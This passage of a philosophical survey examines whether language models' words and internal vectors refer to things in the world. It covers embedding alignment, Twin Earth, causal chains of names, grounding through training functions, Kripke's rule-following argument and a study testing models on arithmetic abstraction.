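Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained spaces share a structure, and they think Huh and colleagues have considerable evidence that the shared part is growing. They reject the further claim that this structure represents the fundamental level of reality. In one of their examples, the English word "dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese equivalent is near the Portuguese words for these, and pictures of dragons are near pictures of serpents and monsters. The spaces agree even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also cite John Locke's experiment in which someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both into the same water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so "hot" may describe the person as much as the water.

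This objection works better against the allegory of the cave than against the hypothesis itself. Huh and colleagues write of a statistical model of reality, and such a model could include facts about which things people imagine together, without any of those facts being fundamental. Either way, the dragon example matters for reference. If text and image representations can agree as closely about dragons as about serpents, their agreement doesn't show that a word refers to anything.

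Ramidi and Scharp offer a simpler explanation of the agreement, taken from Søgaard's earlier work. Someone describing a hike is likely to write "mountain", "trail" and "camping", because hikers encounter mountains, trails and campsites together. Things occur together in people's experience, which causes the corresponding words and parts of pictures to occur together too. They suggest that a language model's words may need only the right patterns, with the right kind of cause, to have meaning.

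The patterns don't copy experience exactly, since people tend to mention what is unusual, such as a black sheep when most sheep are white. On this account, the relations among vectors also don't fix meaning by themselves, which is a bigger difficulty for the strong thesis. The same vectors with a different cause would have a different meaning, or none. Ramidi and Scharp present the account as a sketch, and much depends on which causes are of the right kind.

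They also consider whether the agreement comes from people rather than the world. Cameras record light that humans can see, usually from about head height, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Text and images may therefore agree in the way two newspapers do when both copy a story from one news agency, so that the second report is no further evidence for it. Intelligent beings from another planet might represent the world quite differently, and no existing experiment can rule this out. Ramidi and Scharp propose building virtual worlds with a known structure, generating both pictures and text from them, and checking whether separately trained models recover that structure.

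Because people produced both the text and the images, agreement between them is weaker evidence that models learn what reality is like apart from us. This matters less for the claim that "cat" refers to cats, because English speakers decided what "cat" covers. If photographers and writers both sort animals as English speakers do, that might even help explain why the embedding spaces fit cats better than some stranger class.

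The agreement might also come from shared training methods. Ramidi and Scharp note that many embedding methods use the same few mathematical operations and so may give different data a similar shape, much as compressing different files gives them all the same format. The shuffling test partly addresses this worry because it leaves the shape of each space unchanged and only breaks the pairing of particular items across spaces. A general similarity in shape therefore cannot raise the corrected score.

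### From agreement to reference

Søgaard uses the alignment experiments to argue that language models have more than relations among words. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions, from referential meaning, which connects expressions with things. He then sorts the existing views into five:

| View | Inferential meaning | Where reference comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
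| Syntax only | No | Nowhere |
| Inference only | Yes | Nowhere |
| Internal structure | Yes | A match between the model's space and other representations |
| Communication | Yes | Chains of use that connect the training text with things |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Feedback from people, for models that receive it |

Bender and Koller hold that models have only syntax, though Søgaard suspects they would accept inference as well. Piantadosi and Hill allow only inference, while Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to communication. Søgaard defends a sixth view, which combines internal structure with outside causes. He thinks matching structures may settle what colour words refer to, but that proper names depend more on chains of use.

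His argument for the role of internal structure is that if language models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without supervision. Researchers have done this, so he concludes that the models have learned something more.

The first premise is doubtful. Given a large collection of chess games recorded in English and another in French, with every move written out in full, a reader who knew neither language could work out that "bishop" and "fou" (literally "jester") name the same piece, because both move only diagonally. The patterns within the two collections are enough to match the words, without access to anything outside chess. An unsupervised dictionary could likewise come from two sets of inferential relations that happen to have the same structure.

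Matching words with pictures is better evidence. Søgaard says the experiments support at least weak reference, which connects words with some other representation of the world. He distinguishes this from strong reference, which connects words with the world itself. He adds that people don't generally have direct access to things either, only to some representation of them.

Weak reference does little to answer the permutation argument. Suppose a perfect alignment pairs the vector for "cat" with the average vector of cat photographs. We can still reinterpret both vectors as being about cherries, and they will agree as well as before. Alignment can show that two representations are about the same thing without showing which thing that is. The natural way to rule out cherries is to point out that light from a cat made each photograph, which is a fact about causes rather than the layout of either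 space.

We don't refer only to representations. Someone who says "the cat needs feeding" isn't talking about an image vector or a pattern in the brain, because neither can be fed. If the remark is about the animal, something has to connect the representation with the animal, and comparing the spaces presupposes that connection.

Ramidi and Scharp apply alignment to Bender and Koller's octopus, which has learned the statistics of the islanders' messages but has never seen a coconut. If the octopus had a camera, it could compute vectors for its pictures, try many ways of mapping them onto the islanders' words, and keep the mapping that fits best. It could then use that mapping to produce a picture of a coconut. They argue that in this way the octopus could find out what "coconut" refers to.

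This might work as a way of learning, but the practical obstacles are serious. An octopus at the bottom of the sea would photograph fish and kelp, while the islanders write about coconuts and ropes. Schnaus and colleagues could match ten words with ten groups of pictures because they had made sure that the words and pictures covered the same ten classes. Ramidi and Scharp also concede a good deal in their reply to Bender and Koller. They give the octopus a camera and assume that it already knows what its pictures refer to, whereas Bender and Koller's complaint was about a system that had only text.

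### Who finds the match?

Schnaus and colleagues matched words with pictures by comparing the distances the language model had learned, using a separate program to search for the pairing. This didn't change the language model. It never received an image vector, so its success at predicting text can't have depended on the match.

Søgaard thinks that language models meet the condition that a system must exploit a correspondence, because they use relations among their vectors to draw inferences. He cites studies in which models did better at various tasks when their structure was closer to that of a knowledge base or of models for other languages. This evidence is suggestive, but more training could produce the correlation by improving both structure and performance. An experiment that changed only the match would be more convincing, and Williams proposes one.

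Tree rings can match rainfall closely without representing it correctly or incorrectly. Trees grow wider rings in wet years, at least in dry regions, so researchers can slide a sequence of rings along a rainfall record until the two patterns fit. Rain caused the pattern, and the sequence is irregular enough that usually only one position fits well. Yet if insects stunt the tree in a wet year, the narrow ring isn't an error about the weather. The rings carry information about rainfall without setting a standard that a ring could fail to meet. A text embedding space may carry information about cats in much the same way, unless something about how the model works or was trained adds such a standard.

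When researchers fit a map between two sets of vectors before comparing them, it is still harder to tell whether a match comes from the vectors or from the map. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy and Lutterbach (2026) compared the vectors that models of different sizes gave to the same objects in two astronomical surveys. Larger models showed better agreement mainly after the researchers fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other. The fitted maps were far from simple rotations, so they changed which vectors were close together. A linear map could recover the information, but the original distances reflected it much less well.

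Engineers can also build the map into a system. Koepke and colleagues mention work by Merullo and colleagues in which a learned linear map carries vectors from a vision model into a language model, with both models otherwise unchanged. The combined system itself uses the match between representations when it answers questions about a photograph, and a bad map would make it call cats trucks. But the system also has a camera, and someone trained the map on captioned pictures.

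## Do causal history, use and human feedback fix reference instead?

A photograph shows one cat and not her identical twin because light from the first cat produced it. Externalists think that what a word refers to similarly depends partly on its causal history and on the community that uses it. If they are right, the layout of a language model's vectors doesn't settle what its words refer to, but the origin of its training text might.

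### The same text about two liquids

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before either planet has any chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water". Putnam argued that the word nevertheless refers to H2O here and to XYZ there. Mandelkern and Linzen, who retell the case in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that we could truly say "There is no water on Twin Earth". They add that chemists didn't change the word's meaning when they discovered that water is H2O.

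The case works even better for embeddings than for people. (Human bodies are mostly water, so nobody here could have an exact double there, but two files of text can match to the last comma.) Suppose that writers on the two planets have produced exactly the same text, and that engineers on each planet train word2vec on it with the same settings and random seed. Then:

1. Training computes the vectors from the text and the settings, so both planets get the same vectors, number for number.
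2. "Water" refers to H2O in the Earth text and to XYZ in the Twin Earth text.
3. So the same vectors go with two different referents, and can't by themselves determine which one the word has.

Saying that some referents are more natural than others doesn't help here, because XYZ is just as natural a kind of stuff as H2O. One could use that reply, though, against the permutation argument, which supports a similar conclusion by reinterpreting "cat" to apply to cherries.

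A defender of the strong thesis could say that the two words don't differ, because "water" applied to both liquids all along. Or they could say that the vectors fix a rule, something like "the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers around here", which picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The second reply is more plausible, since it explains what the two communities have in common. But "around here" means near the writers, and the vectors don't contain the writers' location. The rule also relies on words like "river", and the permutation argument applies to those too.

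If externalism is true, vectors alone don't fix reference. But a model trained on Earth's text may still refer to H2O when it prints "water". Our word gets its referent partly from its history, and the model's word may have the same history.

### Luke, Peano and the ants

The usual externalist account of names comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if they can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker doesn't need a description that fits only Feynman, because the chain leads back to him.

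Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because Gödel proved it. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His text is false, which is possible only if "Peano" refers to Peano, since the same claim about Gödel would be true. Now suppose some ants crawl across the sand in a pattern that looks just like Luke's sentence. Their pattern isn't about anyone, because no chain connects it with Peano.

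Luke's case also suggests that a name's causal history can fix its reference even when someone else fits its vector better. If thousands of articles repeated the mistake, Gödel might fit the vector for "Peano" better than Peano does, but the name would still refer to Peano.

Now suppose a language model trains on the article and prints Luke's sentence. Neither the model nor Luke has met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience is no reason to deny that its words refer, but they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. That depends on whether the right kind of chain runs through the model, and so on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They take models' apparently ordinary conversation as persuasive evidence that models do belong, until someone finds a good reason to exclude them.

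They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brainwaves. Izzy learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and Luke's sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. But Izzy wants to get out, so the example can't show that reference is possible without wants or intentions.

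Other people can fix what a speaker's word refers to through their expertise as well as through causal chains. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they have said something false. Putnam's explanation is partly that ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees. A model that can't tell the trees apart could be in the same position, if it can defer to anyone.

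This account makes the reference of the *output word* determinate. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and their argument doesn't assign content to any internal vector. They do give vectors a smaller role in disambiguation. "Kiwi" has one history that leads back to birds and another that leads back to fruit, and something has to select one of them in "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The speaker's intention seems to do this when a person says the sentence, and the contextual vectors can do it in a model because they differ between the two senses.

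An internalist, who thinks that meaning depends on what is inside the speaker, can accept much of this for names and still doubt that it explains meaning in general. "Dragon" and "not" are both meaningful, but the causal chain for "dragon" leads back to stories and paintings rather than to a dragon, and "not" doesn't stand for a thing at all. I think the externalist's best reply is to accept this limit. Causal history is supposed to explain what words refer to when they refer to something, and a word like "not" may get its meaning from the inferences it allows. The externalist case then covers names and words like "water", but it doesn't fully explain what a language model's sentences mean.

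### Why not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag uses the example of water to argue that a word's history can't determine which thing it refers to. Water is about 89 per cent oxygen by weight, so whenever people have pointed at water and called it "water", they have also pointed at oxygen.

He relies on a theory of explanation on which "why?" always means "why this, rather than that?". Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that John had untreated syphilis and José didn't. The explanation must mention something that is present in one case and absent in the other. Applied to "water", the test gives different results for different rivals:

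| Question | Does the word's history supply a difference? |
| --- | --- |
| Why does "water" refer to H2O and not XYZ? | Yes: H2O was there when people used the word, and XYZ wasn't |
| Why does "water" refer to H2O and not oxygen? | No: both were there every time |

An externalist could add that we defer to chemists, but we would need to defer to exactly the right uses of "water". Chemists who use the word near H2O also use it near oxygen. An externalist might reply that they use it only for *pure* samples of H2O, and never for pure samples of oxygen, but chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. Their scientific uses vary too. A chemist who wants warm water for a bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment may not. Ostertag doubts that anyone could explain how we defer to the right uses without mentioning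 speakers' beliefs or abilities.

His target is "naïve externalism", the view that history *alone* grounds reference, and he acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse it. A less naïve externalist can say that use also helps fix reference. People say that water freezes at 0 °C and that it contains oxygen. If "water" referred to oxygen, the first claim would be false and the second would be very odd. History narrows the candidates to things that were present, and the pattern of use then favours H2O. A text-only model can learn much of this pattern. Use can narrow reference further here than in the permutation argument, because the histories of "freezes", "contains" and the other words also restrict what those words refer to. The chemists' different standards may leave some mild indeterminacy about isotopes, like the vagueness of "tall".

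A second reply is that the oxygen problem concerns how "water" first came to refer to H2O, or how a community keeps it referring to H2O. People solved that problem, whatever the solution is, long before there were language models. A child who learns the word today doesn't have to solve it again, and neither would a model, as long as the model can acquire the word with its reference intact.

### Does the model need an intention?

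Kripke suggested that the person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so their use of the name isn't part of the chain that leads back to the emperor. Ostertag regards this intention as essential to Kripke's account. He accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he has doubts about both.

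*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from models' apparent lack of intentions. On this view, a word's content depends on an intention, so words produced without one have no content at all, determinate or not. Westera and Boleda also tie reference to speakers, but they allow that words have a meaning apart from reference.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, offers the most detailed reply. He assumes that models have no mental states, and asks exactly which intentions a chain requires. His answer depends on whether someone is picking up a name for the first time or using it later:

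| What the speaker intends | When first picking up the name | On each later use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To refer to one particular person the speaker can identify | Too demanding | Too demanding |
| To refer to whoever the others refer to | Plausible for people | Too demanding |
| Nothing that conflicts with how others use it | Not enough | Enough |

The top row would require speakers to know who the name stands for, but Kripke's examples show that they don't need to. On later uses, people mostly produce names automatically, without thinking about matching other speakers. Only the first use needs something more, and Koch argues that the intention to match other speakers matters there because it keeps the new speaker's use continuous with the old one. A language model's design does this instead, because engineers build models to use words as the training text uses them, so a model can't decide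 to name an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch extends the conclusion to what he calls paradigm terms, roughly words like "water" that get their reference from sample cases. He thinks models' names can also refer on the rival theories of Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information or thoughts that people associate with it.

Koch's argument makes reference easy to achieve. A program that chooses each word at random from those that followed the previous word somewhere in a book also takes its words from people who used them to refer. If "Peano" refers when a language model prints it, it may well refer when this program does. A defender can accept that, because "Peano" on a strip torn from a newspaper still refers to Peano, even though the strip has no intelligence. But then we can't infer anything about a model's abilities from the fact that its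 names refer.

Another reply to the argument from intentions is that the intention need not belong to the machine. A departure board at a railway station can display "The 10:42 to Leeds is delayed" without anyone having written that sentence. The sentence is still meaningful, and can be false, because people set up the board to give information in English. A critic will say that the board's designers chose its words and linked them to the timetable, while nobody assigned a meaning to each of a language model's words. That difference is real, but the engineers intended the model to write English, where the words already have meanings, and it is hard to see why they would need to assign those meanings again.

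Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have the intentions that reference requires. They think the required intention could be just an implicit tendency to go along with one's community, like the one we attribute to a child who can't explain what reference is. They also mention work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who deny that language models belong to our speech communities but hold that the models' words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible. On this view, as on Koch's, the *output word* has determinate reference, which comes from a language people already speak.

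Borrowing can't explain new names, because they have no earlier use to borrow from. Koch suggests that a model could in principle introduce a name by description, as in "let Bertha be the tallest tree in Leeds". If the words in the description already refer, and one tree is the tallest, then "Bertha" has a referent as soon as people adopt the name. But the model has nothing to point with, so it could not introduce a name by pointing.

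### From words to vectors

All of this concerns the words a model prints. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside the model are about anything. They adapt a problem from Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each string of symbols leads only to more symbols. A language model seems to be in a similar position, since it uses arithmetic to turn vectors into more vectors.

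Researchers often say that a system needs "grounding", but they mean several different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which connect a representation of "dog" with different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images of dogs, or other sensory representations |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
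| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation of dogs with actual dogs. Every other kind of grounding connects one representation with another, and so assumes that something else has already connected the second with the world. Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, because their role in inference may be all there is to their meaning.

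This elimination seems right, but it only identifies the relation that needs explaining. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the *function* of carrying that information. Information alone is too common, since every effect carries information about its cause. As with the tree rings, it also leaves no room for error. A function does, because something can have a function and fail to perform it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that stops still has that function. Some cells in the visual cortex similarly have the function of detecting edges. They misrepresent the picture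 in Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew, because they respond to edges that aren't there.

The information condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet. Dogs affect what people write about dogs, and the text affects the vectors. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, and they can still think about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a chain in which things in the world shape human practice, practice shapes language, language shapes the training data, and training shapes the model's parameters and internal states. On its account, any reference in a model is derivative, because the grounding still comes from what people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of "intrinsic" meaning, by which they mean only that it doesn't depend on someone interpreting the model now,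 so a vector's meaning could be intrinsic in this sense and still come from people.

### What feedback selects for

A vector's function is harder to establish. Chatbot developers usually collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Williams argued that when raters favour true answers, this training can make giving true answers one of the model's tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply similar reasoning to the model's internal states.

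One common method, direct preference optimisation, shows what this involves. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. The model initially gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.25, and a rater prefers "Canberra". Training then tries to increase

σ( β × [ log(p(Canberra)/p₀(Canberra)) − log(p(Sydney)/p₀(Sydney)) ] )

Here p₀ is an answer's probability before this training, p is its current probability, and σ is the function that word2vec uses to turn a number into a probability. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the expression is σ(0), or 0.5. If β = 1 and training swaps the two probabilities, the expression rises to σ(log 2 − log ½), which is σ(1.39), or 0.8.

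The rater preferred "Canberra" because it is Australia's capital, so a fact about the world influences the training even though the formula doesn't mention Australia. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the training therefore selects internal states because they carry information about such facts, and this gives those states the function of carrying it. A state with that function can also be wrong, so a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states that represent the world. On this view, content belongs primarily to the internal vector, and the printed word gets its content from the vector. The vector gets its content from its function, so the model doesn't need an intention to refer.

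Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" like training on human feedback made the difference between having content and lacking it, since models are already impressive before this training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters. Some very simple organisms have internal states with content, while a complex system could produce impressive text without any. This seems a good answer, and Twin Earth supports it, since there too reference can differ while the vectors stay the same. But the argument from human feedback covers only states that affected the ratings. If no rater compared two answers about beeches, it gives no reason to think that this training made any vector refer to beeches.

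It is also unclear which facts the training selects for. Suppose raters mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will prefer the answer "Sydney", so a state that tracks raters' beliefs will do better in training than one that tracks the truth. Where raters are right, the two do equally well. We could therefore describe the state's function as tracking capitals or as tracking raters' beliefs about capitals, much as the frog's state could be about flies or about flies and bees. A defender can reply that the facts explain most of the ratings, and so explain why the states survived. That is plausible for capitals, but less so for subjects on which raters are often wrong.

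Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to settle this. They say in a footnote that traditional worries about determinacy are misguided if theories of content are scientific theories, meant to explain how systems behave. Their account may well explain how a vector comes to be about the world at all, but unless we share their attitude to determinacy, it doesn't yet explain why the vector is about one thing rather than a closely related alternative.

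### Could prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes give internal states a function that involves the world. There are usually many ways to describe the same situation. Suppose a collection of text reports 1,000 facts, each in 50 wordings. A model could store all 50,000 sentences, or it could store just 1,050 items, the 1,000 facts and the 50 ways of wording them. The second method takes far less space and also helps the model handle new combinations of facts and wordings. Training should therefore favour states that track the situations the text describes.

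Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers still found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses this information to predict moves, and it presumably learned to encode it because it helps with prediction.

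This is strong evidence that training on text can produce states that track something the text never describes directly. But the position on an Othello board follows completely from the list of moves. On a Twin Earth, identical transcripts might record a ritual with black and white pebbles. A model trained on them would have the same internal states, and would need no contact with discs or pebbles to predict the next line. The experiment shows that the model represents the structure of the game, and Othello may be nothing more than that structure. But the position of a real city doesn't follow from any list of sentences about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that games are unusual in having a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and they expect prediction to ground a general language model only in limited areas.

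They also suggest that a prompt can set a task whose success depends on the world. In one experiment, researchers gave a model examples that matched colour words with red, green and blue values, and prompted it to continue. The right answer depends on what the colours are like. On this proposal, the model infers the task from the examples and favours activations that help with it. But nothing outside the model corrects those activations, and the model's parameters don't change. Calling this process selection therefore stretches the idea that explained why hearts are for pumping blood.

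Training on images wouldn't automatically do more to fix reference. OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Its success depends on matching these pairs, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its internal states have the function of tracking anything beyond them. In a later post on their paper, they are more hopeful about recent robots that learn from images, language and movement together. Training can favour a robot's internal states because they help it bring something about in the world, so its success depends on what happens there rather than on a rater's judgement.

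### Identical copies with different histories

If content depends on history, two models could be exactly alike and differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a version of the philosophers' "swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. In their version, engineers train one language model in the usual way and set another's parameters at random, and by chance all the parameters match. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model's states are about the world, while the other model's states are about nothing.

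This is hard to believe at first. A natural objection is that content should make some difference to what a system does, yet the two models would give the same answers, and no experiment on their vectors could tell them apart. Editing the same fact in each would change both in the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the consequence. The accidental model has never learned anything, so there is no fact about which of its outputs succeed and which fail. Kripke's account of names gives a similar result, since no chain connects the model's "Peano" with Peano, and its printed sentence is like the ants' pattern. But a short period of further training would begin to give the model's states functions, and if a user asked it about Peano, it could perhaps pick up the name from the question, as Koch thinks chatbots can. Ordinary copies of a trained model aren't affected. A company that copies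 a model to a thousand machines does so because of how training shaped it, so each copy has a history that leads back to the training.

They also discuss a model that is trained only to predict text but happens to end up with the same parameters as one that received feedback too. The first model's states would have whatever content prediction can provide, but none that depends on feedback.

One could avoid these results by basing function on how people use a model now. The accidental model would then acquire content as soon as someone used it to answer questions about geography. But the grounding problem was to find meaning that doesn't depend on people's interpretations, and a function that depends on users' purposes comes close to depending on their interpretations. In either case, the numbers alone don't determine the content.

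History may also give the vector and the word different contents. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states represent features that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. The classifier described earlier learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them. Its label "wolf" is an English word and refers to wolves, whatever goes on inside the network. But the internal state that triggers the label may have the function of detecting snow, if training rewarded detecting snow. When the network labels a husky in the snow "wolf", the label is incorrect, but the internal state may still represent the snow correctly.

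## Do embeddings contain a rule for correct use or only a record of past use?

Learned vectors come from what people have written, and people misapply words too, as the network did with the husky. Critics who call embeddings descriptive and not prescriptive often mean that the vectors summarise how people have used a word but don't determine which of those uses were correct.

### Mistakes count like any other use

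"Arcane" means known or understood by only a few people, but some writers think it means ancient. Suppose that a small invented collection of text contains both uses:

| | Near "secret" | Near "temple" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "arcane", used correctly | 4 | 0 |
| "arcane", used to mean ancient | 0 | 3 |
| "arcane", all uses | 4 | 3 |
| "ancient" | 3 | 4 |

The cosine between "arcane" and "ancient" is 0.60 if we count only the correct uses and 0.96 if we count all of them. Word2vec learns from totals like those in the third row, and it can't discount the mistakes, because every pair of neighbouring words adds one to a count no matter who wrote it. Deleting the sentences about temples wouldn't fix this, because "They found an arcane temple" is a mistake if the writer meant that the temple was old, but not if they meant that it was mysterious.

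A contextual model might give the two uses of "arcane" different vectors, as it does for the two senses of "mouse". The vectors could fall into two groups in the same way for both words, even though both senses of "mouse" are correct and one use of "arcane" is a mistake.

We also can't assume that the larger group is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) discusses a distinction between linguistic mistakes, like the one about "arcane", and empirical mistakes, where someone knows what a word means but is wrong about the world. If nearly everyone used "arcane" for ancient things, that would probably become one of its meanings. But if nearly everyone who wrote about a certain poisonous mushroom called it edible, the word still wouldn't apply to it, even though counts of use would show the same kind of majority in both cases.

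### Plus and quus

Even a corpus without a single mistake might not supply a rule. The reason is an argument that Kripke found in the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982. It uses an invented function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument, which goes roughly like this:

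1. Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (If she has added larger ones, we can choose a higher limit, since there are always numbers she has never reached.)
2. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125.
3. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus. In that case, if she wants to go on using the word as she did before, she should answer 5.
4. Her past sums don't refute the sceptic, because every one of them fits quus as well as plus.
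5. Jones might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.
6. If no fact about Jones settles what she meant in the past, then no fact settles what she means now, because the sceptic can ask the same question tomorrow about today.

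The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and allows Jones a perfect memory of everything she has ever done or thought. What the sceptic asks for is the fact that makes "plus", as Jones used it, stand for that function. Kripke calls the suggestion about quus "absolutely wild", and he rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything. But since the suggestion is not logically impossible, he thinks that some fact ought to rule it out. (Lewis's appeal to naturalness would favour plus, because quus needs an exception, though it is unclear whether naturalness applies to mathematical functions.)

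The reinterpretation in the permutation argument changed every word at once and left the truth value of every sentence unchanged. But plus and quus give different answers to a sum that Jones hasn't done yet.

An embedding is in much the same position as Jones's past sums. Every corpus is finite, so we can define a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers larger than any in the corpus. The text then fits both functions, and so do any vectors that a program computes from it. A static embedding doesn't even give a sum for 68 + 57. It has vectors for "68", "plus" and "57", but someone has to add a procedure for getting a number out of them.

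The same problem arises for words outside arithmetic. Philosophers call an object "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. If that date is the day after the engineers finish collecting their text, everything people wrote in it about green things fits the hypothesis that "green" means grue.

### Answers to sums that nobody has written down

Unlike a table of vectors, a whole language model produces answers to new sums. If its parameters are fixed and it always chooses the most probable token, it gives one definite reply to every prompt short enough for it to process, including sums that appear nowhere in its training text. If it replies "125" to 68 + 57, its behaviour doesn't fit Kripke's original version of quus.

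Dispositionalists apply this idea to people. On the simplest version of their view, Jones means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum, even if no one has asked her for it.

Kripke's sceptic replies that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, and we can define quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it near Alpha Centauri, though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there without changing its nature, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. A language model has the same kind of limitation, but its limit is more exact, because it can process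 only a certain number of tokens. Engineers can often raise the limit, but only by altering the system, so the dispositions that cover the longer sums belong to the altered system.

Dispositions to make mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and her answer is correct. Likewise, if a model's "plus" stood for whatever function the model computes, the model could never add wrongly.

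Dispositionalists answer by counting only dispositions in good conditions. In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to correct sums approaches zero as she answers more questions. This handles occasional slips well. The encyclopedia's objection is that Jones could satisfy the condition while meaning some quus-like function and computing it incorrectly. To exclude every such function, the description of normal situations would apparently have to include the fact that she means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

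A setting that makes a language model choose tokens very randomly might be the equivalent of being drunk for a person. But models also make mistakes when the randomness is switched off and nothing else interferes. An engineer could add that conditions are normal only if the model has a calculator. That would improve the answers, but the engineer would have chosen the condition because it produces sums, and so would already be treating addition as the standard.

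### Testing models for a rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) take Kripke's argument as a reason to change how researchers test language models. They compare a model's training text to Jones's past sums. A test on unseen examples adds only finitely many more cases, so a high score doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They propose testing two abilities that they think people need to go beyond examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

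They tested ten open models without tools: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, OLMo 2 with 32 billion, and SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million. They switched off Qwen3's mode for reasoning at length before answering.

The main abstraction test used 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d. It then had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. In the hardest version, the largest number in each problem had 13 digits:

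| Model | Solving the second problem directly | Applying its own formula | Applying its own formula, 13-digit version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

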